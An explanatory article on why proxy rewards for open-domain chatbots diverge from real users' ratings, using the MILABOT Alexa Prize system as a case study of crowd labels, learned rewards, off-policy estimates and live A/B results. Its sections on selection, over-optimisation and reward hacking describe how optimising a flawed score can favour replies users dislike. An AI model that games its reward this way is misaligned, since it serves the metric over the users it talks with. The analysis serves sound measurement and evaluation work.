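# Proxy rewards and real user ratings in open-domain chatbots

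## What a proxy reward is and why it can part from user ratings

An open-domain chatbot talks with people about whatever they bring up, rather than performing a fixed task such as booking a table. Examples include the "socialbots" that university teams built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition in 2017 and the companion characters and general assistants that people now message on their phones. Developers train these chatbots to satisfy users, but training requires a score for every reply the chatbot tries, and users give scores rarely and late. Developers therefore compute a substitute score, called the *proxy reward*, and train the chatbot to raise it. The outcome it stands for, here users' satisfaction in real use, is the *target*. The two can agree fairly well on conversations a developer has already recorded but diverge once the developer starts training the chatbot to raise the proxy.

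### How a score becomes behaviour

Training changes a chatbot's *policy*, the rule or model that determines what it says next from the conversation so far. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as the strategy an agent follows to choose an action in a given state. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation and the action is the reply. Some policies only choose among replies written by other components. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes one such system, MILABOT, an Alexa Prize entry in which 22 response models proposed replies and the policy usually sent the one it scored highest. In later systems, the policy is a language model that writes the reply itself.

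The score usually comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's judgments of replies to predict a label, a rating or a reaction. The policy then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The method is cheap because nobody has to read the new replies during this process.

*Best-of-N* is the simplest way to use such a score: draw N replies from the policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Developers can do this live, or they can train the policy on the winners, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did at Meta with N = 4. Most training of this kind also includes a *KL penalty*, a term that keeps the new policy's outputs statistically close to the old policy's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over outputs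 drawn from P, where P and Q are the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the same output. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ old policy),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

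Developers can test whether the new policy is better in several ways, some of which cost more than others. *Offline evaluation* scores the policy on stored data, without new users. *Off-policy evaluation* is a related method that estimates how a new policy would do from conversations recorded under an older one. It is harder because those conversations would have gone differently under the new policy. In an *A/B test*, the developer assigns users at random to different versions and compares outcomes such as ratings, *engagement* (how many people talk to the chatbot, and how much) or *retention* (the share who come back after a set number of days).

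### Why conversation has no natural score

Success is harder to measure for an open-domain chatbot than for a restaurant booking system, which succeeds when the user gets a table. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, who ran the Alexa Prize evaluation at Amazon, write in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) that a chatbot has no explicit goal beyond an interesting or enjoyable conversation, and that this lack of an objective is a main obstacle to measuring progress. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) makes the same distinction between narrow-domain systems, which have task success rates, and open-domain chat, which needs a measure of whether the dialogue is engaging, interesting and coherent. Developers also cannot judge a reply by comparing it with a reference answer, since almost any remark has many good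 replies that share no words.

Asking users is the obvious remedy, but their ratings vary widely. In the Alexa Prize, where users rated each conversation from one to five stars when it ended, Venkatesh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 stars. At that spread, a developer needs about 1,800 rated conversations per version for a true difference of 0.1 star to reach twice its standard error. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) states more generally that ratings of whole conversations often cannot distinguish one model from another. A rating at the end also doesn't show which reply earned it, as Amazon's later overview of the competition, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), points out. Reactions to single messages would solve that problem if users left more of them, but at Meta, Han and colleagues counted a heart emoji on roughly one message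 in a thousand.

### The chain from crowd label to satisfaction

Proxies often stand on other proxies. A common arrangement looks like this:

crowd label → predicted user score → recorded user score → satisfaction

A *crowd label* is a rating of one reply by a paid online worker who is not in the conversation. A *user score* is a real user's rating of a conversation they have just had. Serban and colleagues used both to develop MILABOT. They had crowdworkers rate candidate replies for appropriateness and trained a model on those labels. They wanted to raise the scores that Alexa users gave, but noted that it was unclear whether such labels tracked those scores. So they trained a further model to predict the user scores, with the predicted crowd labels among its inputs.

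Each step loses information. Crowd workers judge whether a reply is appropriate, which is only weak evidence of whether a particular user will like the conversation. The predicted user score then captures only part of what determines the recorded score, because there is little training data and a transcript doesn't contain everything that affects a user's rating. MILABOT's predictions correlated at 0.40 with crowd labels and at 0.19 with user scores. Finally, the recorded score is an imperfect measure of satisfaction. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the ratings people gave language models with what the same people said in interviews straight afterwards. The ratings were much more lenient and correlated only weakly with the sentiment of the interview answers.

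It is tempting to check each link on its own, find a positive correlation every time, and conclude that the whole chain holds. That doesn't follow. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out when it does: if X correlates with Y and Y with Z, X and Z need not correlate positively unless the links are strong enough. For links of strength a and b, the end-to-end correlation can fall as low as

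ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Even if a proxy correlates at 0.6 with an intermediate measure, and that measure correlates at 0.6 with user ratings, both respectable figures in this field, the proxy can have a correlation of −0.28 with user ratings. The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* shows that two equal correlations guarantee a positive overall correlation only when each is above about 0.7, and adds that weaker ones still tend to give a positive result on average. A chain of modest correlations is therefore some evidence for the proxy, but developers who can compare the proxy with user ratings directly should do that instead.

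### Five sources of a gap

A proxy reward can diverge from users' satisfaction for five reasons, which call for different remedies: the raters are not the users, the raters judge single replies instead of whole conversations, many users leave no rating, things outside the chatbot affect ratings, and training favors replies that the proxy wrongly scores highly.

Alexa Prize data clearly show the effect of changing the rater. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) had an experienced annotator mark every reply in a set of real conversations as appropriate or not, and also rate each conversation. The average of the reply marks correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' conversation ratings but at only 0.16 with the users' ratings. The annotators could reread the transcript, while the users, who were speaking aloud, may have forgotten how the conversation began.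 The transcript also left out tone of voice. An automatic estimate of the users' sentiment, based partly on the sound of their speech, correlated at 0.38 with their ratings. Outsiders have similar trouble with written text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), human annotators and language models reached only low to fair agreement with the emotions that writers reported for their own posts. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45.

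Many developers now use a language model as the outside rater. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which a user had complained about a reply and had a model revise the reply twice, once with the complaint in view and once without. When only the revision informed by the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases if a large model had written the revisions and 54% if a small one had. I would not rely on the exact figures, because another AI judgment decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed poorly with human checkers on these conversations (kappa 0.24). However, the judge showed the same failure on replies in which the researchers had planted a known error, where the AI judgment of what was fixed agreed well with humans (0.81). It picked the large model's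 corrected reply only 55% of the time, compared with 81% for the small model's.

Judging replies one at a time misses anything that depends on the sequence. MILABOT's crowdworkers saw at most the last four utterances. "Can you tell me more?" can be a good reply in that context but irritating the sixth time, and averaging reply scores doesn't penalise the repetition. Averaging can also understate the effect of a single serious error. *Soda-Eval* (2024) found a dialogue's lowest-scoring turn more representative of its quality than the mean of its turns, on the reasoning that one critical error spoils the whole dialogue. *DynaEval* (2021) cites an earlier result in which the best chatbots of the day beat humans on several reply-level criteria, including interestingness, but scored far below them on the coherence and likability of whole dialogues.

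Missing ratings can bias the average when whether a user votes depends on what the rating would have been, which statisticians call *missing not at random*. Ratings missing at random would do little harm. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80% of its users, and dissatisfied users are five times as likely to vote. Only 44% of the votes will then be positive. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this kind of bias on a public dataset and found that the plain average of the votes was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. *WildFeedback* (2024) also reports that chatbot users give feedback more often when dissatisfied.

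Missing ratings can also make the average too high. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-support conversations, of which 537 ended with a rating. A language model that read the transcripts estimated satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5 for the customers who rated and 2.91 for those who didn't. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study comes from a vendor of such transcript analysis, covers support rather than open-ended chat, and relies on a model that the researchers could check only against customers who rated. Serban and colleagues, who developed MILABOT, trained only on rated conversations and suspected a bias in the same direction. They thought users who left no score had probably found the system very poor or lacking a feature they expected. When comparing two versions, the most important question is whether the pattern of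 missing ratings differs between them, because a version that drives unhappy users to quit before the rating prompt will get a higher average.

Outside influences on a rating include speech-recognition errors and the user's mood, age and expectations. Venkatesh and colleagues observed that some people came to the socialbots for accurate answers and others for a friendly listener. Random assignment in an A/B test spreads such differences evenly across the versions, so with enough users they mainly make the comparison less precise. A reward model lacks this protection. If children ask for more jokes and also rate more generously, a model fitted to the ratings will give jokes a higher reward, even if the jokes didn't cause the higher ratings.

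### What selection does to the proxy's errors

The remaining source of a gap between proxy rewards and user ratings is selection, which arises only when someone optimises for the proxy. Every proxy overrates some replies and underrates others, so picking the highest-scoring reply out of many partly selects for replies the proxy overrates.

Best-of-N lets one calculate how much. Suppose that, across the candidate replies at some point in a conversation, the proxy and the target are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and are linearly related) with correlation r. Let σ be the target's standard deviation, and let z be a reply's proxy score, counted in standard deviations above the proxy's average. Then

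target = average + r × σ × z + a remainder unrelated to z.

The highest of N proxy scores has an average z of m, which depends only on N and is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. The remainder averages zero because it plays no part in the selection, so the expected gain in the target is r × σ × m. With r = 0.4, best-of-4 gains 0.41σ and best-of-16 gains 0.71σ. With r = 0.19, the gains are 0.20σ and 0.34σ, and a developer would need about 40 candidates to match the better proxy's gain with four.

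These gains are smaller than they may look. Here σ is the spread among the replies available at one moment. It must be much narrower than the 1.5-star spread in scores across all users and conversations, so multiplying by 1.5 would overstate the gains in stars. The proxy's rise is also a poor guide to the gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the case where the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and shows that the proxy's rise under selection is divided between target and noise in proportion to their variances. The target's share is r², so for every point the proxy rises, the target rises by 0.16 points at r = 0.4 and by less than 0.04 at r = 0.19.

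Still, in this simple case, stronger selection never makes the result worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the shortfall *regressional* Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. It distinguishes this from *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal were related.

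A single bad reply can illustrate the extremal kind. Suppose one candidate in 50 is a reply that the proxy scores above all others but users rate 3σ below the ordinary average. It is selected whenever it is among the N candidates, which happens 8% of the time with N = 4 and 28% of the time with N = 16. The table gives the average change in the target compared with sending a random candidate, which would be the bad reply 2% of the time.

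| Correlation among ordinary replies | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 4, with the bad reply | Best of 16, with the bad reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | +0.41σ | +0.71σ | +0.21σ | −0.26σ |
| 0.19 | +0.20σ | +0.34σ | +0.01σ | −0.53σ |

Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises the proxy in every case, but when the bad reply is present, it turns a gain in user ratings into a loss. A sample of stored replies that lacks the bad one won't reveal this loss. Repeated training makes the problem worse. If a retrained policy reproduced the winners of best-of-4 exactly, a second round of best-of-4 would equal best-of-16 from the original policy. Four rounds would equal best-of-256, and the bad reply would then make up more than 99% of the chatbot's replies.

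*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy so far that the target stops improving or falls; *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the stage at which the target falls. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy without providing what the proxy was meant to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations the starting policy gets into, and hacking as optimising that proxy with the result that the true reward is lower than under the starting policy. The best-of-16 results with the bad reply meet the second condition, a lower true reward.

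The likelihood of such losses depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that normally distributed errors do little damage even when only the highest-scoring candidates are kept. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, so that extreme ones are not very rare, the proxy and the goal can correlate negatively among the top candidates. The paper's rule of thumb for the heavy-tailed case is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 should not be used to select more strictly than the top 49%. Keeping one reply in four would require a correlation of about 0.97.

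A KL penalty limits the drift toward rare replies, but its effect also depends on the tail of the error distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty can raise the target without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while staying almost indistinguishable from the old one and serving users no better, because making a few wildly overrated replies slightly more likely adds very little KL divergence. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed on most of their tests, which is mildly reassuring. But they measured the distribution of the rewards, not the errors, because measuring the errors would have required knowing what the replies were worth to users.

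## MILABOT: learning a reward from crowdsourced labels

The researchers who built MILABOT at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms could train on nearly 200,000 crowdsourced labels of single replies and a few thousand scores that Alexa users had given to whole conversations. They trained five policies on different combinations of these labels and scores. All five used the same network design and chose among the same candidate replies, so they differed mainly in the reward and how they learned from it.

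### How MILABOT chose a reply

MILABOT talked with people through Amazon's Echo speakers. At each turn, its dialogue manager passed the conversation so far to the 22 response models and collected their replies. Some models filled in templates. Alicebot used thousands of hand-written patterns, and Elizabot imitated a psychotherapist by turning remarks into questions. Others took replies from sources such as Reddit comments, *Washington Post* reader comments, film subtitles, some 2,500 fun facts or web search results. One model, BoWEscapePlan, had 35 all-purpose lines, such as "I don't know", for when the other models produced nothing useful.

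MILABOT sent a few priority replies automatically, such as the answer to a user who asked its name. Otherwise, the policy chose among candidate replies, which varied widely. For a user who had just mentioned owning two rabbits, Serban and colleagues list "bye doggie", a request to elaborate, the fact that male rabbits are called bucks, and a cheerful remark that two is a good number of rabbits.

The network scored each candidate reply using 1,458 features of the reply and the conversation, including the words they shared and the type of response model that had proposed the reply. Two hidden layers condensed these features into five probabilities, one for each possible crowd label, and a last layer turned them into a single score. The team kept the network small because scoring had to take less than 150 milliseconds, or the delay might annoy users.

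### What the crowdworkers rated

The team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To keep the task light, it showed workers only the last four utterances of each real conversation, along with four candidate replies. Workers rated every reply from 1 (inappropriate or senseless) to 5 (excellent). The team collected 199,678 labels and used 137,549 for training, 23,298 for tuning and 38,831 for testing.

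The researchers asked for one overall rating because workers tend to disagree about narrower qualities, such as whether a reply is on topic. They note that even an overall rating usually produces only fair agreement. Workers still had a reason to mark down dull replies, because the rating screen defined a 3 as acceptable but not interesting and a 5 as highly appropriate and interesting.

The researchers read through the labels and found that workers often overrated generic replies that would fit almost any conversation. Workers saw only four utterances at a time, so they could hardly notice that the bot kept repeating these replies.

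The team lowered some labels by hand. It changed every 5 to a 4 for four response models that produced mostly generic lines: Alicebot, Elizabot, BoWEscapePlan and a model that retrieved film subtitles. It also took one point off any reply that contained only stop words, which are common words such as "it" and "is" that carry little content. A model that answered questions about films had malfunctioned during the labelling because of a bug, so the team capped its labels at 2.

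This correction is crude. A generic Alicebot reply labeled 4 kept that label, so it still ranked above a more specific reply labeled 3. The cap also applied to Alicebot's good replies, such as the one about the rabbits, because it depended on which model produced a reply, not on what the reply said. A fixed deduction also can't reflect how much a generic reply harms a conversation, which depends on how often the bot has already used one. The team based the correction on its own reading of the labels and didn't fit it to user scores, so the resulting reward combines the workers' judgment with the developers'.

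*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) rates whether a reply makes sense separately from whether it is specific to the conversation, while MILABOT's workers had to judge both with one number. The paper includes a deliberately dull program, GenericBot, that answers questions with "I don't know" and statements with "ok". Raters marked some of its replies as sensible but not specific. Across the chatbots in the paper, specificity was closely related to how human the chatbot seemed (R² = 0.89), which suggests that users notice it. Modern reward models can have the same weakness as MILABOT's workers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a bias toward vague answers that touch on many aspects of a question without giving concrete information.

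### Supervised AMT: predicting the crowd label

The first policy, Supervised AMT, learned to predict the crowd labels and always sent the candidate with the highest predicted label. For each candidate, the network estimated the probability P(k) of each label k, and the score was the average label those probabilities implied:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

These weights space the five labels evenly, so one excellent reply and one very poor reply get the same total as two acceptable ones. A user might disagree if the very poor reply ruined the conversation.

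The correlation of 0.40 with crowd labels, mentioned earlier, is this policy's Pearson correlation on the test labels. Its mean squared error there was 1.10, about 15% lower than the 1.30 from always guessing the average label. Some of this agreement may come from the team's own adjustments to the labels. The test labels probably include these adjustments, because the paper describes them before the split into training and test sets. A network whose input includes the type of model that proposed a reply can easily learn that Alicebot never gets a 5.

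Supervised AMT still clearly outperformed the simple policies the team compared it with. The replies it chose had an average label of 2.63, compared with 2.25 for a hand-written policy that used Amazon's question-answering service Evi when it could and Alicebot otherwise. About 8% of its choices had the top label, more than double the share for the simple policies. But 46% were poor or very poor, partly because the response models sometimes produced nothing better.

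### Predicting the user score

Since crowd labels might not track user scores, the researchers also fitted a reward model directly to the scores. They split 4,340 scored conversations into 3,255 for training and 1,085 for testing. The model had to predict the final score from any single turn, so a good reply and a bad one in the same conversation had the same target.

With so little data, the team used a linear model with only 23 features and averaged five versions of it. On the test conversations, the model's predictions had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, of 0.19 with user scores. Its squared error was 0.96, only about 3% lower than the 0.99 from always guessing the average score.

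Even the correlation of 0.19 may overstate how well the model could choose between replies. Nine of its features describe the candidate reply: five label probabilities from Supervised AMT, a marker for priority replies, whether the reply is generic, and two measures of its length. The other 14 describe the user's last remark and the length of the conversation so far. Because the model is linear, those 14 add the same amount to every candidate at a given moment and cannot affect which one it chooses. They can still help it predict which conversations will score well. How well it chooses replies depends on the correlation among candidates at the same moment, which the test does not measure. If that correlation is below 0.19, the best-of-N gains calculated earlier for 0.19 are too high.

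The team trained two policies with this reward model. They started the first, Supervised Learned Reward, as a copy of Supervised AMT, then adjusted it to match the predicted user scores on recorded conversations. The second, Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward, used the same predictions in a different training algorithm.

### Off-policy REINFORCE: learning from recorded scores

That algorithm, REINFORCE, can also learn from user scores without a reward model. The policy gives each candidate reply a probability, and the algorithm raises a reply's probability according to the reward that followed it. The team applied REINFORCE to conversations that an earlier version of MILABOT had held, so they called the policy *off-policy*. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) reports over five thousand such conversations with scores, from 30 June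 to 24 July 2017.

Recorded conversations contain too many of the replies that the old policy favoured. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying each recorded outcome by

weight = probability of the reply under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old policy.

Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, the old policy tells a joke 80% of the time and a fact 20% of the time. In 100 recorded conversations, the 80 with jokes average 3 stars and the 20 with facts average 4, which gives an overall average of 3.2. A developer wants to know how a new policy would do if it told the joke 40% of the time and the fact 60%. Each joke gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and each fact gets 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The estimate is

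(80 × 0.5 × 3 + 20 × 3 × 4) ÷ 100 = 3.6 stars.

This is the right answer, since 40% at 3 stars and 60% at 4 stars also averages 3.6. No user had to talk to the new policy to get it.

The method becomes unstable in long conversations because a full correction multiplies the ratios for every turn so far. With the same ratios, a conversation with ten facts would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and one with ten jokes would have a weight of about 0.001. A handful of conversations would then determine the result. To make training more stable, the team *truncated* the weight, keeping only the ratio for the current turn. The truncated weight corrects for how often each policy would choose that reply at that point, but it is biased because it ignores the possibility that the new policy would have changed the earlier turns.

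They also had to assign a share of the final score to each reply. They divided the score equally among the bot's replies, but gave a reply nothing if the user's next remark was negative. In a 5-star conversation with ten bot replies, each reply would receive 0.5, or 0 if an angry comment followed it. This *reward shaping* gives the algorithm some information about individual replies, but it adds another proxy, since a user can sound angry for reasons unrelated to the last reply.

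If the team applied the formula exactly as printed, dividing by the number of turns would also make learning favour replies from short conversations, even when users disliked them. Each reply in a 40-turn conversation with 5 stars would earn 0.125, while each reply in a four-turn conversation with 1 star would earn 0.25. Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward avoids this by replacing the divided score with the reward model's prediction for that turn, though it still gives a reward of zero after a negative remark.

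### Plentiful labels or relevant scores

The researchers explained the differences between these policies in terms of bias and variance. *Bias* is error that remains however much data a developer collects, and *variance* is error that comes from having too little data. Supervised AMT has low variance because it learned from a large number of labels, each for a single reply. Its bias is high because those labels don't measure a user's satisfaction with a whole conversation.

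Off-policy REINFORCE, by contrast, learns from the scores the team wanted to raise, but it has only a few thousand of them. Each score covers an entire conversation and depends on much besides the replies. Detecting a difference of 0.1 star takes about 1,800 rated conversations per version, so the 4,340 used for the reward model would be enough to compare two versions that precisely. But learning when to prefer each of 22 response models is much harder. The researchers placed the two policies with a learned reward between these extremes.

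This argument explains why a developer might reasonably prefer the less relevant data, but it understates the bias in Off-policy REINFORCE. The paper mentions the truncated weights as a source of bias, but there were others. The policy started as a copy of Supervised AMT, and the team retrained only one late layer to avoid overfitting, so the policy still relied on conversation features learned from crowd labels. The rule about negative remarks also changed what the policy was trained to maximise.

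Alana, another team's bot in the same competition, also chose among replies from several components, but relied more directly on users. *Social Dialogue using an Ensemble Model with Neural Ranking* (2017) describes how the team trained the ranking system on real users' feedback, despite finding that feedback noisy and sparse.

### Q-learning in a simulated conversation

The Montreal team designed its fifth policy, Q-learning AMT, to keep using the plentiful labels while accounting for what happens after a reply. The researchers gave the example of a user who asks to talk about politics. A political joke may please the user for one turn, but the user will then be disappointed that the bot can't discuss politics. A short news story may be less entertaining at first but lead to factual questions that the bot can answer. A policy that only predicts the label of the next reply can't make this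 trade-off.

One solution is to let the policy practise on a simulated user. A full simulator would have to write the user's next remark, which the researchers thought was probably as hard as writing the bot's replies. Their simulator, the Abstract Discourse MDP, predicts only a few properties of that remark. (MDP stands for *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a situation in which an agent acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state.) It works as follows:

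1. The simulator starts with an abstract description of the user's last remark: one of ten types, such as a greeting or a personal question; one of three sentiments; and whether the remark is generic. This gives 60 possible states.
2. It randomly picks a real recorded conversation whose last user remark fits the description.
3. The policy chooses one of the candidate replies to that conversation.
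4. Supervised AMT estimates the probability of each crowd label for the chosen reply. The reward is the average label on a scale from −2 for very poor to +2 for excellent.
5. The simulator draws one label at random from those probabilities. Three small neural networks then use the label, the reply and the conversation to predict the description of the user's next remark, and the process returns to step 2.

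The policy learned from these simulated conversations through *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward of each reply plus the rewards likely to follow. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, so later rewards count for less. The team tried factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so a reward three turns ahead counted for 0.1%, 0.8% or 12.5% as much as an immediate one. Even at 0.5, rewards more than a few turns ahead carried little weight.

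The simulation is also much less coherent than a real conversation. Step 2 picks a new recorded conversation at every turn, so the user might be talking about rabbits in one turn and an election in the next. The policy can learn that a very poor reply tends to make users say "What?", but its own earlier replies never appear in the next conversation, so it can't learn what happens when it keeps repeating itself.

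The predictions of the next remark were only modestly informative. Their perplexity was 19.5, about as uncertain as a choice among 19 or 20 equally likely states. Predictions based only on how often each state occurred had a perplexity of 23.9.

This training uses no user scores. The reward comes entirely from the crowd-label model, so looking ahead addresses only part of the bias. The policy considers more than one reply at a time, but it still learns from paid workers' labels instead of users' ratings. Even so, Q-learning AMT earned the highest average score in the first test with real users.

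Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, developed the same idea into a general method. The "bottleneck" is the small set of abstract states through which the simulation passes at each turn. The paper proves a limit on how far a policy's estimates of future reward can be from the correct ones, and divides the error into four parts:

- The simulator may group together situations that have different values.
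- It may have too little data to learn what follows a reply.
- The old policy may have recorded an unrepresentative set of conversations.
- The simulator may be too simple to describe what really happens.

All four parts concern the simulated world. The proof assumes that the reward is correct, which is reasonable for the paper's other test, a small text adventure game in which the goal is to complete a task. Training in the simulator raised the share of games completed from 15% to as much as 36.8%. A later version of the study, *The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2020), repeated the experiment with better starting policies and raised completion from 30.1% to as much as 63.3%. For MILABOT, however, the reward was a prediction of crowd labels. Even a perfect simulator would have trained the policy to please crowdworkers, and the proof doesn't limit how much that could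 differ from pleasing users.

### What offline evaluation could establish

Before testing the policies on users, the team evaluated them offline in three ways. It calculated the average crowd label of the replies each policy chose, estimated each policy's user score with importance weights, and ran each policy through 500 simulated conversations. The table gives the results from the original MILABOT paper, but I left out the simple Alicebot-only and random policies. The "score per turn" column is the estimated score divided by the estimated number of turns.

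| Policy | Average crowd label | Estimated user score | Estimated turns | Score per turn | Simulated reward per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evi and Alicebot rules | 2.25 | – | – | – | −0.29 |
| Supervised AMT | 2.63 | 2.06 | 8.19 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | – | 0.94 | 3.66 | 0.26 | −0.73 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | 2.61 | 2.45 | 10.08 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | – | 1.29 | 5.02 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
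| Q-learning AMT | 2.64 | 2.08 | 8.28 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Serban and colleagues point out that two of these comparisons favour particular policies by design. The simulator's reward is Supervised AMT's own score, so no policy can beat Supervised AMT on reward per turn. Off-policy REINFORCE has a similar advantage in the estimated user score, because it was trained to maximise that same estimate on other conversations.

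The estimated user scores have a more serious problem. With truncated weights, the average weight should be about 1 for any new policy, as long as the old policy sometimes gave every reply that the new one favours. In the example with jokes and facts, 80% of the weights are 0.5 and 20% are 3, which averages 1. The estimated number of turns is the sum of these weights per conversation, so it should have been about the same for all five policies, but it ranged from 3.66 to 10.08. This is most likely because the policies differed in how much probability they gave to the recorded replies.

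This affects the estimated scores too. Since no reward is negative, a policy can raise its estimate by favouring recorded replies that users liked, or by favouring recorded replies of any kind, but only the first would help users. Dividing by the estimated number of turns largely removes the second effect and leaves the policies almost indistinguishable, at 0.24 to 0.26 per turn. Off-policy REINFORCE's 18% lead over Q-learning AMT disappears. The researchers advised caution about that lead because of the truncation and the training objective, and the per-turn figures suggest that it had almost nothing to do with user satisfaction.

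Supervised Learned Reward started as a copy of Supervised AMT. After the team adjusted it to match predicted user scores, its reward per turn in simulated conversations fell from −0.15 to −0.73, compared with −0.87 for choosing replies at random. Either users wanted very different replies from the ones crowdworkers preferred, or the reward model had learned mostly noise. Noise is the more likely explanation, because the reward model removed only 3% of the error in predicting user scores.

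Off-policy REINFORCE and Q-learning AMT also behaved differently, despite similar average crowd labels of 2.61 and 2.64. Off-policy REINFORCE strongly preferred Alicebot, one of the models whose labels the team had lowered because their replies were too generic. Q-learning AMT chose Alicebot much less often and used *Washington Post* comments, search results and fun facts more. In one set of simulated conversations, it chose a fun fact 347 times when Supervised AMT would have chosen an Alicebot reply. The researchers described Off-policy REINFORCE as risk-averse and Q-learning AMT as risk-tolerant, since a specific reply can engage a user more deeply but can also derail the conversation.

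## MILABOT: what Alexa users' scores showed

Between 29 July and 21 August 2017, the Montreal team tested MILABOT's policies on Alexa users in three experiments. Q-learning AMT got the highest average score in the first experiment, but its lead over Off-policy REINFORCE disappeared in the two repeat tests. The other four learned policies scored no higher than a hand-written rule, although some had done much better than the rule on the proxies.

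### How the team ran the tests

MILABOT selected a policy at random at the start of each conversation. The first experiment compared all five learned policies with the hand-written Evi and Alicebot rule, and about 200 people scored each policy. Serban and colleagues call the rule a strong baseline, partly because Evi used dozens of factual databases and had been developed for a decade.

The team tested the policies at the same time, so each one had a similar mix of users across the day and the week. They also left the speech recogniser's confidence out of the network's inputs. If they had included it, a policy might have scored higher by handling misheard words better rather than by choosing better replies.

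The researchers dropped scores from anyone who had already rated MILABOT, because an earlier good or bad conversation could influence the next score and returning users probably have more time and patience for socialbots. This reduces these biases in the comparison, but the remaining scores measure only first impressions, not whether a policy becomes tiresome over several conversations.

Conversations without a score didn't count either, so a policy could look better if it drove away more of its unhappy users before they gave one. The researchers suggested having crowdworkers rate every conversation, which would fill in the missing scores but replace the users' opinions with those of outsiders.

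### The proxies beside the user scores

The table compares the team's offline results with the average user scores from the first experiment. The figures after ± are 95% margins of error.

| Policy | Average crowd label | Estimated user score (off-policy) | Simulated return | Actual user score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evi and Alicebot rule | 2.25 | – | −11.33 | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
| Supervised AMT | 2.63 | 2.06 | −6.46 | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
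| Supervised Learned Reward | – | 0.94 | −24.19 | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | 2.61 | 2.45 | −7.30 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | – | 1.29 | −10.19 | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning AMT | 2.64 | 2.08 | −6.54 | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

The simulated return is the total reward over a simulated conversation, averaged across conversations. It is negative for every policy because the average reply scored below "acceptable", which counts as zero. An extra turn therefore usually lowers the return, so a policy can score worse just by keeping the conversation going.

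Supervised AMT had the best simulated return, and its average crowd label was 0.38 points higher than the rule's. But users scored it 0.06 stars lower than the rule, with a margin of error of about 0.30, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.36 stars worse to 0.24 stars better. Crowd labels and user scores both run from 1 to 5, and even 0.24 is less than 0.38, so the improvement in crowd labels didn't fully carry over to user scores and may not have carried over at all.

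The team lowered the crowd labels of generic replies, including Alicebot's, but the users' scores provide no evidence that this correction helped. The rule, which used Alicebot for everything except questions, scored about as well as the policy trained on the corrected labels. However, the test is too small to show that the correction was a mistake, and Evi's answers may have made up for dull replies from Alicebot.

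Supervised AMT and Q-learning AMT also scored almost the same on the proxies. Their crowd labels differed by 0.01, their estimated user scores by 0.02 and their simulated returns by 0.08. Yet users rated Q-learning AMT 0.35 stars higher. A developer using these proxies to choose a policy for release would have had no reason to prefer Q-learning AMT. Going by the off-policy estimate, the developer would have chosen Off-policy REINFORCE, which only tied with the rule in user ratings.

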